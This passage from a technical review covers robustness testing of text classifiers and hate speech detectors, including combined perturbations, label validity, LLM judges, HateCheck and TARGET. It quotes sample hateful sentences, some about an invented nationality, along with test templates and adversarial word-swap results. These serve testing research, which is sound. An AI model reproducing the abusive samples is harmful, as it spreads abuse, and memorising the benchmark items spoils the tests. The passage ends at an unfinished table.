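Of all configurations, 98% combine at least two changes, but one in ten single changes is on the front, compared with about one in 21 pairs and fewer than one in 200 larger combinations. With a small budget, it makes sense to run all the single changes first, then the pairs, and to sample the rest sparingly.

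TESTNAV's search performs less well on text than on images. For the Quora pairs, an ordinary genetic algorithm with a single combined score generally found the front sooner than TESTNAV under both fidelity measures. Across the study's tasks, TESTNAV needed to run between 36% and 89% of the configurations to recover a whole front. With four perturbations at six levels, running every configuration is often a realistic alternative.

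### How both findings can be true

Two sets of experiments use the same kinds of change on the same text task, and their findings are compatible. One suggests that large combinations can be predicted from small ones, and the other suggests that testers who skip combinations miss most of the best trade-offs.

Suppose one typo lowers a classifier's accuracy by 4 points, five typos lower it by 7, and one synonym lowers it by 4. If the effects of typos and synonyms add up, one typo and one synonym together lower accuracy by 8 points. This pair lowers accuracy more than five typos do and, with two edits instead of five, will usually stay closer to the seed. It can therefore be on the Pareto front even though addition predicts its effect exactly. This requires only that repeating one kind of edit has diminishing returns.

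Most of the best trade-offs are also pairs, which TestifAI runs instead of predicting. Predictions that are good on average can still be wrong about the extremes. If two configurations differ by 2 points in accuracy, an error of up to 5 points on each can easily reverse their ranking. A sensible way to use both ideas is to run the single changes and pairs, predict the results of larger combinations, and then run those predicted to be most damaging.

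### From surface noise to changes of meaning

All the text perturbations in the TestifAI and TESTNAV experiments are surface noise. Synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation should not change the label of a question pair, so the tester can expect the same label in every configuration. Neither experiment changed a text's meaning, for example by adding a negation or replacing the target of a complaint.

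There is some reason to expect noise to be more predictable. Each typo or unusual synonym hides a little of the evidence that the classifier relies on, and further edits hide more of it. Changes of meaning can reverse one another. Take the seed "Norlanders are ruining this town" and two changes that each make it harmless:

| Text | Right label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norlanders are ruining this town | abusive | 0.91 |
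| Norlanders are not ruining this town | not abusive | 0.60 |
| It is a lie that Norlanders are ruining this town | not abusive | 0.55 |
| It is a lie that Norlanders are not ruining this town | abusive | 0.24 |

In the table's invented scores, the two changes lower the score by 0.31 and 0.36 separately and by 0.67 together, so the difference of differences is zero. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector classifies the first three texts correctly and the last one incorrectly. To get all four right, it would have to score the last text at least 0.46 higher than addition predicts. An interaction is usually a warning sign when the changes only add noise, but when they alter the meaning, a classifier may need an interaction to be correct. A method that predicts the classifier's scores perfectly could therefore be predicting a wrong classification.

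Fidelity is also a poor guide for such changes. Adding "not" alters few characters, so chrF would score the negated sentence as very close to its seed. If a search like TESTNAV's kept the seed's label for the negated sentence, it would then count the classifier's correct change of output as a severe failure on a faithful text.

A negation is usually either present or absent, without the six levels of severity used for noise, so four such changes make only 16 configurations per seed and ten make 1,024. A tester can often run all of them and has little need to predict the results. The harder task is establishing the right label for each combined text, whereas a noisy text keeps its seed's label.

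## When the right label is still known

A failed test counts against a classifier only if the expected label is right. For a single negation, a tester can usually check the label by comparing the edited sentence with the original. A compound perturbation has more edits that can go wrong, and even if each edit does what it should, the tester still has to work out how they affect the label together.

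### How expected labels combine

Suppose a platform defines abuse as text that makes a hostile claim about a protected group, such as people of one nationality. Negating the claim removes the hostility, and replacing "Norlanders" with "potholes" removes the protected group.

| Text | Hostile claim | Protected group | Right label | Label from counting flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norlanders are ruining this town | yes | yes | abusive | abusive |
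| Norlanders are not ruining this town | no | yes | not abusive | not abusive |
| Potholes are ruining this town | yes | no | not abusive | not abusive |
| Potholes are not ruining this town | no | no | not abusive | **abusive** |
| It is a lie that Norlanders are not ruining this town | yes | yes | abusive | abusive |
| It is a lie that potholes are not ruining this town | yes | no | not abusive | not abusive |

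The last column shows the labels from a shortcut that flips the label once for every negation or change of target, since each of these edits flips the seed's label when made alone. The shortcut gives the wrong label in the fourth row because a text that fails one condition can't become abusive again by failing the other as well. Two negations do restore the label, because both act on the same condition. In the last row, the shortcut gives the right label only because three is odd.

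It is safer to record which condition each perturbation changes, work out which conditions the combined text meets, and apply the definition last. The label then depends on the definition, as it should. For example, replacing "Norlanders" with "my neighbours" removes the protected group, so the text is no longer abusive under the two-part definition, but it keeps its label under a definition that covers hostility toward anyone.

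Two edits that each preserve the label can also change it when combined. For example, the seed "I hope the Norlanders fracture a limb on stage tonight" meets a definition that covers wishing injury on a nationality. Changing "fracture" to "break" alone, or "limb" to "leg" alone, keeps that wish. Making both changes gives "I hope the Norlanders break a leg on stage tonight", which is how people wish performers luck. A detector that flags each single change but not the combination is therefore right all three times, but a tester who copied the seed's label would wrongly record a combination-only failure.

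Gradual weakening is probably more common than accidental idiom. "Some Norlanders are ruining this town" is still hostile, and many readers would say the same of "Norlanders are arguably ruining parts of this town". With all three softenings, "Some Norlanders are arguably ruining parts of this town" may no longer be hostile enough to keep the original label. Conversely, an edit meant to change the label can be too weak to do so.

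### The arithmetic of invalid cases

If each edit has a 90% chance of giving the text its intended label, and the edits succeed or fail independently, all three edits in a combination succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. Real edits are not independent. Edits that are correct on their own sometimes conflict when combined, as in the theatre example, and two mistakes sometimes cancel each other out.

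When there are only two labels and the tester has assigned the wrong one, a classifier that gives the right label appears to fail. Let v be the share of valid cases and e the classifier's true error rate, and assume that e is the same on valid and invalid cases. The measured failure rate is then

m = v·e + (1 − v)(1 − e)

The first term counts real errors. The second counts false alarms, where the classifier is right and the tester is wrong. For a classifier that is wrong on 5% of texts however many changes they contain, the formula gives:

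| Changes | Valid cases | Measured failure rate | False alarms among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 14.0% | 68% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 22.1% | 82% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 29.4% | 88% |

The measured rate doubles between one change and three, even though the classifier is no worse on combinations. Even much smaller shares of invalid cases can matter. In Souani and colleagues' study, combination-only failures made up about 2.4% of all combined cases, so a few invalid cases in every hundred could account for them.

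A tester who knows v can solve the formula for e, but the answer is very sensitive to v. With three changes and a measured rate of 29.4%, the estimated error rate is 0.9% if v is 71% and 8.8% if v is 75%. Estimating v to within two points would take about 1,900 hand-labelled cases.

Reading the apparent failures is a better use of the same effort. They make up 29.4% of the cases in the example, and real errors remain on 3.6% of all cases once the false alarms are removed. Dividing by v, the share of valid cases, gives an error rate of 5.1% if v is 71% and 4.9% if v is 75%, so a rough estimate of v is enough.

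### Word swaps that changed the label

The most direct evidence on false alarms comes from Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*. They used four word-level methods, including CheckList, to generate 8,000 test cases from reviews, sentence pairs and question pairs, and gave each case its seed's label. BERT classifiers appeared to fail 3,262 of them (40.8%). The researchers had three people label each of 500 of these failures, and in 44% the people's label differed from the seed's. For example, one method had changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork" but kept the negative label.

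Huang and colleagues write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 cases triggered real errors. But 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 apparent failures, so it must be the number of false alarms. That would leave about 1,827 real errors, a failure rate of 23% instead of 40.8%. The 44% applies only to the apparent failures. The share of invalid cases among all 8,000 was probably lower, because invalid cases are more likely than valid ones to look like failures.

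Searching for failures makes the right label less certain, because a search keeps any edit that flips the classifier's prediction, including edits that change the text's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until the prediction flips. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

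Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler much stricter. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the original and replacement words, and at least 0.98 for the whole sentence, and they rejected edits in which a grammar checker found new errors. The average rating rose to about 4, and the share of texts on which TextFooler could flip BERT's label fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. This drop shows that most of a classifier's apparent weakness can depend on where the experimenter sets a similarity threshold. The stricter rules must also have excluded some valid edits, so we can't conclude that nearly all the earlier successes were invalid.

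These classifiers and generators are old, but the problem persists with large language models. When Cho and colleagues checked tests of these models by hand, the most common source of false alarms was the altered input itself. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had already noted that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and avoided paraphrase for that reason. Instead, it added a sentence to the passage and counted a case as valid only if that sentence did not contradict the right answer to the question. A tester can often use this approach by choosing changes whose effect on the label is easy to check over changes that merely look small.

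#### Similarity filters

Altered texts that differ too much from their seeds can be discarded automatically, but ordinary similarity scores are poor at identifying them. The unchanged text dominates the score, as it does when chrF compares a sentence with a copy that adds "not". Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject".

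Measures that pair each word with its best match in the other text can miss a change in negation. For example, a review might say "I like the movie" and also say that the writer did not see it at a cinema. If "not" is added to the first statement, the measure matches it perfectly with the "not" already in the original review. BERT-F1, one of TESTNAV's two fidelity measures, matches words in a similar way.

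AEON is a filter designed for this problem. It finds the edited words, scores how similar the few words around each edit are in the original and altered texts, and combines the lowest and average of these scores with the similarity of the whole texts. It also scores how natural the altered text is. Selecting cases with AEON reduced the share of false alarms among the apparent failures from 44% to 26%.

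Even a good similarity filter with a fixed threshold will reject more valid combinations than valid single changes, because each added change moves a text further from its seed. This distorts any comparison between the two. Similarity also doesn't help with label-changing edits, because a sound edit and one too weak to change the label can both stay very close to the seed.

### Editing a text that has already been edited

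One way to make a compound case is to have a generator edit its own output again. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) repeated this for ten steps with MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, using 500 film reviews and a set of newsgroup posts. At each step the editor had to flip the classifier's label, so the target label alternated.

The repetition provides a check that needs no human labels. If an editor turns text A into text B by changing five words, it should need at most five to flip B back, since restoring A would do it. Any excess shows that the editor missed a smaller edit. For an editor f and a distance d, Filandrianos and colleagues define the inconsistency on a text x as

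inc(f, x) = max{0, d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x)}

On film reviews, the average excess over nine steps was 4.7 words for MiCE, 2.2 for Polyjuice and 0.5 for TextFooler. MiCE flipped every label at the first step but only 86% at the ninth. Later steps could also amplify small errors, such as a stray space that MiCE added to one short review. MiCE needed larger edits to move a text away from its original label than to bring it back, probably because parts of the original review remained. Some of its "negative" reviews still contained plainly positive phrases, so a reader might not have agreed that the label had changed.

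The flip rates of the other two editors rose over the same steps, from 87% to 97% for Polyjuice and from 62% to 79% for TextFooler. Polyjuice's rise is hardly reassuring, because in 83% of its first two rounds of edits to film reviews it deleted more than 70% of the text, and later steps edited what was left.

Nobody labelled these texts by hand, so the study measures how edits accumulate, not how often the true label was wrong. An editor can be consistent and still produce invalid cases. TextFooler was the most consistent of the three, yet Morris and colleagues' raters scored its edits at 3.28. For testing, it is safer to apply all the changes to the original seed, as Tailor does, and compare the result with that seed.

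### Labels from rules and trained labellers

When there are too many altered texts to label by hand, the easiest method is to apply a rule, such as "negation reverses the label and everything else preserves it". This rule fails on edits like "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great", which changes the label without a negation. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* measured how much such mistakes harm a classifier trained on the labelled texts.

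The researchers had 1,000 film-review sentences altered by Polyjuice. People labelled 100 of them. A second classifier learned from those 100 to label the rest, using the seed, the seed's label, the altered text and the sentiment classifier's own predictions for both versions. They then trained the sentiment classifier on the altered texts and tested it on others that people had labelled. These are its error rates on negations:

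| Source of the labels in training | Error rate on negations |
|---|---|
| No altered texts in training | 19.1% |
| 100 human labels, the rest from the rule | 14.6% |
| 100 human labels, the rest from the sentiment classifier itself | 13.0% |
| 100 human labels, the rest left out | 4.5% |
| 100 human labels, the rest from the trained labeller | 2.2% |

Leaving out 900 texts worked far better than adding them with labels from the rule. The harm from wrong labels outweighed the benefit of the extra texts, even though negation is the only kind of edit where the rule is meant to account for a changed label.

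The table compares training results, so it is only indirect evidence that the trained labeller's labels were right. The researchers did not check those labels by hand, and they warn that labels may drift as the generator explores new kinds of edit. Labels for test cases also need to be more independent of the classifier than labels for training data. If the classifier under test supplies the labels, it passes every case by construction. A labeller that uses the classifier's predictions as an input, as this one does, may reproduce some of the classifier's mistakes and hide them.

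### Language models as judges

Many researchers now label altered texts with a large language model, which can do this without task-specific training. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on texts that five language models had edited to change their labels. For each editing model, method and dataset, at least two people labelled each of 45 texts. Even the best judges' estimates of the share of labels that had flipped differed from the people's by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

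As judges, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same datasets were often the furthest from the human results, even though they were among the most accurate models on unaltered texts. The models that best matched the human results were unrelated to the model that made the edits and had not been trained on the dataset.

A majority vote of several judges would not have solved the problem, because voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge, and these errors were largely shared. For one set of edited film reviews, people found that 58% of the labels had flipped, while seven judges all gave figures that were too high, from 87% to 98%. For sentence pairs edited by the same model, people found that all 45 labels had flipped, while the judges' figures were all too low, from 58% to 91%.

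The people who labeled the texts may have caused part of the gap. They found a flipped label in all 450 edited sentence pairs, which is hard to reconcile with their only moderate agreement on labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords misled the labelers. In one news example, a model was meant to turn a baseball report into a business story, and it added "stock market" and changed "National League" to "National Exchange". The edited text still mentioned the pitcher and both teams, so it isn't clear that it had a right label.

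Results for small edits are more encouraging. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked six models whether the labels claimed for 1,350 sentence pairs were correct. The pairs came from a collection of items on which people often disagree. Five of the models were right about 80% of the time, and the sixth was right 67% of the time. In the main experiment, one model made edits meant to preserve the label, and another, Qwen3-32B, accepted or rejected them. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label still applied in 45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 comments from a toxicity dataset. The five doubtful sentence pairs involved slight changes in strength, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

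The toxicity figure depends on a single reviewer and only five edits for each feature. One feature was the presence of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered BERT's toxicity score by 67 points on average, the largest effect in the study. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as reliance on a superficial pattern, but some readers would say a comment without its insult is no longer toxic, in which case BERT was right to lower the score.

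Qwen3-32B's results on the difficult pairs give a rough idea of what such a filter could do for compound cases. It accepted 72.7% of correct labels and rejected 84.1% of wrong ones. If it did the same on the three-change cases above, the share of valid cases would rise from 73% to 92%, but it would discard 43% of the cases, nearly half of them valid. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would still appear to fail on about 12% of the cases that remain.

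This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. In practice, both may misread the same double negation. The judge would then reject a valid case that the classifier fails, which is the most useful kind of case in a test suite.

Split votes are still useful for finding cases that a person should read, but they miss many of them. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a judge model voted three times on whether a predicted editing request matched a user's real one. It agreed with a human on 95% of the pairs with unanimous votes and on two of the four with split votes. Of the seven errors in 100 pairs, five had unanimous votes, so sending only the split cases to a person would have caught two.

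Automatic checks do better when the question is narrower. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, reports that an automatic check of edit validity agreed with one annotator on 115 of 128 edits and with the other on 122. The annotators agreed with each other on 111. Checking whether a requested change is present is easier than deciding whether the result is abusive, so it makes sense to automate that check first.

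### Human readers and written definitions

Human labels are affordable for a few hundred texts. Huang and colleagues paid £300 in total for three opinions on each of their 500 cases. Morris and colleagues warn against asking readers whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. To check whether a label is valid, it is best to give readers the same task as the classifier. They should label the altered text without seeing the seed, the intended label or the classifier's output.

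People agree less about how an edit affects a text's label than about the edit itself. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators who checked altered research papers had agreement scores of 0.62 on whether an edit was plausible and 0.57 on whether it was minimal, but only 0.20 on whether it affected the paper's soundness.

Labels for abuse are just as contentious, and the seed texts may be mislabelled. Annotators for *PANDA* (2025), a Chinese dataset of replies to hate speech, reviewed 785 entries collected largely as examples of hate. They labelled 41% as hate speech, 31% as speech against hate, and 28% as neither. If a tester negates a text that speaks against hate and expects the result to be harmless, the expected label may be wrong even before a second change.

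A written definition divides the judgement into parts. To decide whether a text is abusive, the tester can ask whether it makes a hostile claim and whether it targets a protected group, then combine the answers as in the first table. If readers disagree, the tester can see which condition they disagree about. But no definition settles whether every claim is hostile enough, and some readers will find "Some Norlanders are arguably ruining parts of this town" harmless when others don't. Dropping such texts makes the failure rate easier to interpret but leaves out the borderline comments that moderators find hardest, so the tester should report how many cases they dropped and at what order.

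For hate speech, testers can start from cases that people have already checked. HateCheck's English suite has 3,728 of them, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 2,046 linked pairs among them, of which 600 are label-changing and 1,446 are label-preserving. But applying two of the suite's changes to one seed produces a new text that no one has checked, so someone still has to work out its label from the definition of hate speech and check it.

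## Testing abuse detectors with single and combined changes

HateCheck is the best-known suite of test cases for hate speech detectors. Researchers have since adapted it to other languages, written new cases for it with a language model, and used it to check explanations of classifiers. HateCheck mostly tests one feature at a time. The best evidence on combinations comes from two other studies. One paired familiar targets with familiar insults in unfamiliar combinations, and the other applied two surface changes at once to texts that moderation software had flagged.

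### What HateCheck contains

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021, covering 29 "functionalities", or kinds of text that a detector should handle. They chose these from earlier research and interviews with people at civil society organisations. Eighteen are hateful, such as threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 are harmless but share words with hateful text, such as counter-speech that quotes an insult to condemn it.

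Most cases come from short templates filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers wrote two kinds of harmless case one by one: reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and innocent words that look like slurs. Five annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that case and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

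Some harmless cases are close to minimal pairs with hateful ones, and others are not:

| Hateful case | Harmless case | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| I hate {group}. | I love {group}. | the feeling |
| You {group} make me sick. | You make me sick. | whether a group is named |
| All {group} like them are vile. | All cocktails like these are vile. | the target |
| {group} are scum. | Statements like "{group} are scum" are deeply hurtful. | a quotation and its condemnation |
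| You are just a {slur} to me. | I had this queer feeling we were being watched. | nearly everything |

If a detector gets only one text of a pair right in any of the first three rows, the tester knows which change it mishandled. The tester learns much less from a failure in the last row. HateCheck results usually give a separate accuracy for each functionality, so they don't show whether a detector got both texts in a pair right.

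The original results are now history, but they show why a single accuracy figure is a poor summary:

| Detector | Hateful cases right | Harmless cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja (commercial) | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right more often than either BERT classifier. Both BERT classifiers and Perspective wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs, most counter-speech and most sentences like "No {group} deserves to die", where a negation cancels the hate. They apparently relied on the hostile words and failed to account for how the rest of the sentence changed their meaning.

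HateCheck can also reveal weaknesses that a detector's own test data miss. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, trained a DeBERTa classifier on 1,000 posts. Its F1 score for hate was 0.65 on held-out posts from the same collection, but on HateCheck it ranged from 0.10 for cases about trans people to 0.25 for cases about gay people. Adding 30,000 training texts made by simple word edits raised the HateCheck scores to between 0.40 (women) and 0.64 (black people). Casula and Tonelli describe the new scores as more even across groups, which is true of the ratio between the highest and lowest scores, but the absolute gap grew from 0.15 to 0.24.

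*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests in each of ten languages, except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so an auditor who relies on it will miss one of the main failures that the English suite tests for.

### Language-model moderators and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are still hard for systems built on language models to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The audit used 300 real posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the community concerned.

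The detectors agreed poorly with the annotators' majority view. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use. Results were worst for the slur reclaimed within black communities.

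WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. It was built to screen conversations with chatbots, so this result is better evidence of how it performs on social media than of its quality in its intended role. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to all the systems that only return a flag or a score, because the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, which largely determines whether a post is abusive.

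Instructions improved some models' results and worsened others'. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones, so the instruction raises the risk of missing real abuse. Llama 3 did worse when given definitions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

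The same post can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it, so the decisive change may not be in the text. A tester can keep the post fixed and vary a statement about its author. This is a single perturbation of the context, and it can work only if the detector accepts context.

### GPT-HateCheck: more natural cases, less control

HateCheck's templates produce stiff sentences and use the same insults for every group, whereas real abuse draws on different stereotypes for each. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of the 29 functionalities, leaving out the five that concern spelling. The prompts included a short instruction for each functionality and sometimes an example from HateCheck.

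A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then checked each case. For harmless sentences in which a negation cancels hate, the check had two steps:

1. The model judged whether the text contained a negation.
2. A program deleted the negation, and the model judged whether the remaining text was hateful.

A case had to pass both checks. This is useful for any label-changing perturbation because it tests whether the change is responsible for the label. Across all functionalities, the checks reduced 5,874 cases to 4,731.

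People then reviewed 951 of the unfiltered cases, all about either trans people or no protected group. The intended label was right for 91.5% of these cases and for 92.7% of those that passed the filter. An expert judged that 83.3% fitted their functionality before filtering and 88.6% after. The filter discarded about a fifth of the cases, and it raised the share that fitted their functionality more than the share with correct labels.

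The generator produced faulty cases for some functionalities. For reclaimed slurs, it wrote "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. For abuse of an unprotected group, it wrote a call to eradicate heterosexuals, labelled "non-hateful", although most definitions of hate speech treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. Jin and colleagues conclude that people may still have to write the cases for reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms.

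The new cases exposed weaknesses that the templates had missed. HateBERT, then close to the state of the art, did worse on the generated cases in 10 of the 13 hateful functionalities and better in only one. The difference reached 30 percentage points for hate phrased as a question and for two other functionalities. Many of the generated texts were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. On harmless cases, however, HateBERT did worse on the templates in seven of 11 functionalities.

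HateBERT's average scores help to explain both results:

| Suite | Hateful cases | Harmless cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.911 | 0.633 | 0.278 |
| GPT-HateCheck | 0.765 | 0.356 | 0.409 |

HateBERT gave lower scores to the generated cases, whether or not they were hateful. On average, it separated hateful from non-hateful generated cases better than it did for the templates. Some of the apparent failure to detect certain kinds of hate may therefore come from a threshold that suits blunt language but is too high for politer text.

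The comparison also can't show that the question form caused the errors. A HateCheck question asks why all members of a group are "repulsive". A generated one asks why trans people think they "deserve special rights", which is less explicit and draws on a different stereotype. Because GPT-HateCheck generates each case from scratch, testers have no seed case to help them separate these differences. They could easily address this by turning each generated question into a statement and running both versions.

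### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) replaced words to study two ways a classifier can depend on a group's name. The name is *necessary* for a flag to the extent that replacing it removes the flag, and *sufficient* to the extent that the flag stays when other words are replaced. For a good hate speech detector, "women" should be fairly necessary in "I hate women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, since most sentences about women are harmless.

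To estimate the two scores, the researchers blanked out random sets of words and filled each gap with one to seven tokens from a GPT-2 model, which they had trained only on harmless text so that the new words would not add hate. Versions of the text with the name blanked out count towards necessity, and versions that keep it count towards sufficiency. A version's weight is 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency, where k is the number of words replaced and n is the length of the text. Replacing "women" alone therefore counts three times as much towards necessity as replacing the whole three-word sentence, and a version that keeps only the name counts most towards sufficiency.

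Changing only the group's name, as in an ordinary word swap, helps test whether the name is necessary for the detector's prediction. Testing whether the name is sufficient requires a compound perturbation, which keeps the name and changes much of the rest of the text.

Balkır and colleagues calculated both scores for explicitly hateful HateCheck cases about women and Muslims. They did so for six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate or abuse in general. They then compared sufficiency with how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive statements about the same group:

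| Training data | Sufficiency, "women" | Wrongly flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Wrongly flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

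Sufficiency scores and error rates rise together, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 12 pairs of classifier and group, even though the sufficiency scores come from hateful sentences and the errors from harmless ones. But sufficiency doesn't predict the error rate itself. Similar scores of 0.71 and 0.74 went with error rates of 36% and 78%.

Low necessity scores suggested a different fault, which was flagging harmless text. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups (0.54 and 0.65), and it flagged 37% of harmless complaints about objects. The one trained on Vidgen's hate labels had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none of those complaints.

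Balkır and colleagues found that when the generator was free to choose its changes, the texts it produced often combined several HateCheck functionalities. The model turned "I hate {group}" into "This is a subreddit I hate", which changes both the word order and the target. It turned "{group} are the dumbest people" into "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people". The researchers describe this as a combination of negation and phrasing, but it also replaces the group, which makes at least three changes.

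Free generation found harmless targets that HateCheck does not include, such as activities ("I hate crying") and events ("I hate surprises"). This makes it a good source of ideas for perturbations, which the tester can then run one at a time.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar pairings

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete study of combined changes of meaning. Real abuse tends to pair particular insults with particular groups, and comparisons with terrorists, for example, are often aimed at Muslims. A detector trained on such posts may learn the pair as a unit and miss the same comparison when someone uses it against another group.

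The researchers started from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 English posts in which annotators marked the parts that matter. In "Artists are parasites", "Artists" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison. The post is not hate speech under PLEAD's policy because being an artist is not a protected characteristic. Other labels mark threats, negative opinions, support for hate crimes, hateful organisations or events, and a "negative stance", meaning the post's author rejects a hateful message.

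They used these parts to build a balanced synthetic dataset, U-PLEAD, grouping similar expressions and writing a grammar to combine them with targets. Every target appears equally often with every kind of insult or threat, and each expression appears equally often in hateful and harmless posts. In the simplest design, 40 protected groups and 20 kinds of dehumanising comparison give 800 pairings, with 16 posts for each. Two language models turned the combinations into 364,261 posts.

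#### Recognising a known threat

In the cleanest experiment, Calabrese and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, to mark threats. One version learned from PLEAD and the other from a sample of U-PLEAD of about the same size. The scores are F1 scores out of 100 for labelling the right words:

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.82 | 56.60 |
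| U-PLEAD | 73.02 | 76.05 |

The model trained on real posts scored 17 points lower on the balanced posts, even though its training data contained every threat in that test. Most of the errors were missed threats. For example, it flagged "should be shot" in a direct insult about one group but missed the same words in a post that attributed the view to "some people" and named Indigenous Australians.

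That example changes more than the pairing, because it also reports someone else's opinion. Some of the synthetic posts are awkward, and roughly 30% contain extra expressions that do not affect the label, so the drop could come partly from unfamiliar prose. But unfamiliar prose should also have hurt the model trained on U-PLEAD when it was tested on real posts, and that model lost only three points. The results are good evidence that the model that lost 17 points had learned to associate threats with their usual contexts, although new pairings alone probably account for less than the full drop.

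#### The TARGET benchmark

The second part of the study evaluates how detectors classify whole posts. The TARGET benchmark has eight tests with more than 1,000 synthetic posts each. Four combine a target with an insult or threat, and four combine a hateful organisation or event with an expression of support. Unlike the threat experiment, most of these tests include parts that are absent from U-PLEAD, so they measure how well detectors handle new vocabulary as well as new pairings.

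The researchers trained some Gemma and Llama models to choose a class directly and others to mark the parts of the post, after which fixed rules determined the class. The next table gives results for models trained on 75% synthetic and 25% real posts. "New" means the part does not occur in U-PLEAD.

| Test | Gemma, parts | Gemma, direct | Llama, parts | Llama, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target, familiar expression | 60.1 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
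| Familiar target, new expression | 59.7 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 53.0 |
| Both new | 57.4 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 51.4 |

The test in which both parts were new was always the hardest, but only by 0.5 to 2.3 points compared with the harder of the other two tests. This gives little sign that performance collapses when the two difficulties are combined. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because the tests use different posts and there is no matching test of hateful posts in which both parts are familiar. Without that baseline, it isn't possible to calculate the result to expect from the separate effects.

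Across all eight tests, models trained only on real posts scored between 46.2 and 46.9. The 75% mixture raised this to between 49.0 and 50.3, and the best result, 51.5, came from the direct Gemma classifier with 90% synthetic posts. On real PLEAD posts, the 75% mixture lowered the scores of the models that mark parts by less than two points. It lowered the direct classifiers' scores by 12 points, a large loss for a gain of about three points on TARGET.

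A score of 50 can understate how much hate speech these models detect. The task has five classes, so calling a threat a "dehumanising comparison" counts as an error, although a moderator would still see the post flagged. The labels are also noisy; an expert who checked 100 posts per test found that 76.25% were right. If the models never matched a wrong label by chance, a score of 50.3 would correspond to about 66% on correctly labelled posts.

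#### More harmless posts flagged

Two of the tests contain only harmless posts, in which the author rejects a hateful message. Here the mixed training data made the models that mark parts worse. The share of posts they wrongly flagged was:

| Test | Model | Real posts only | 75% synthetic |
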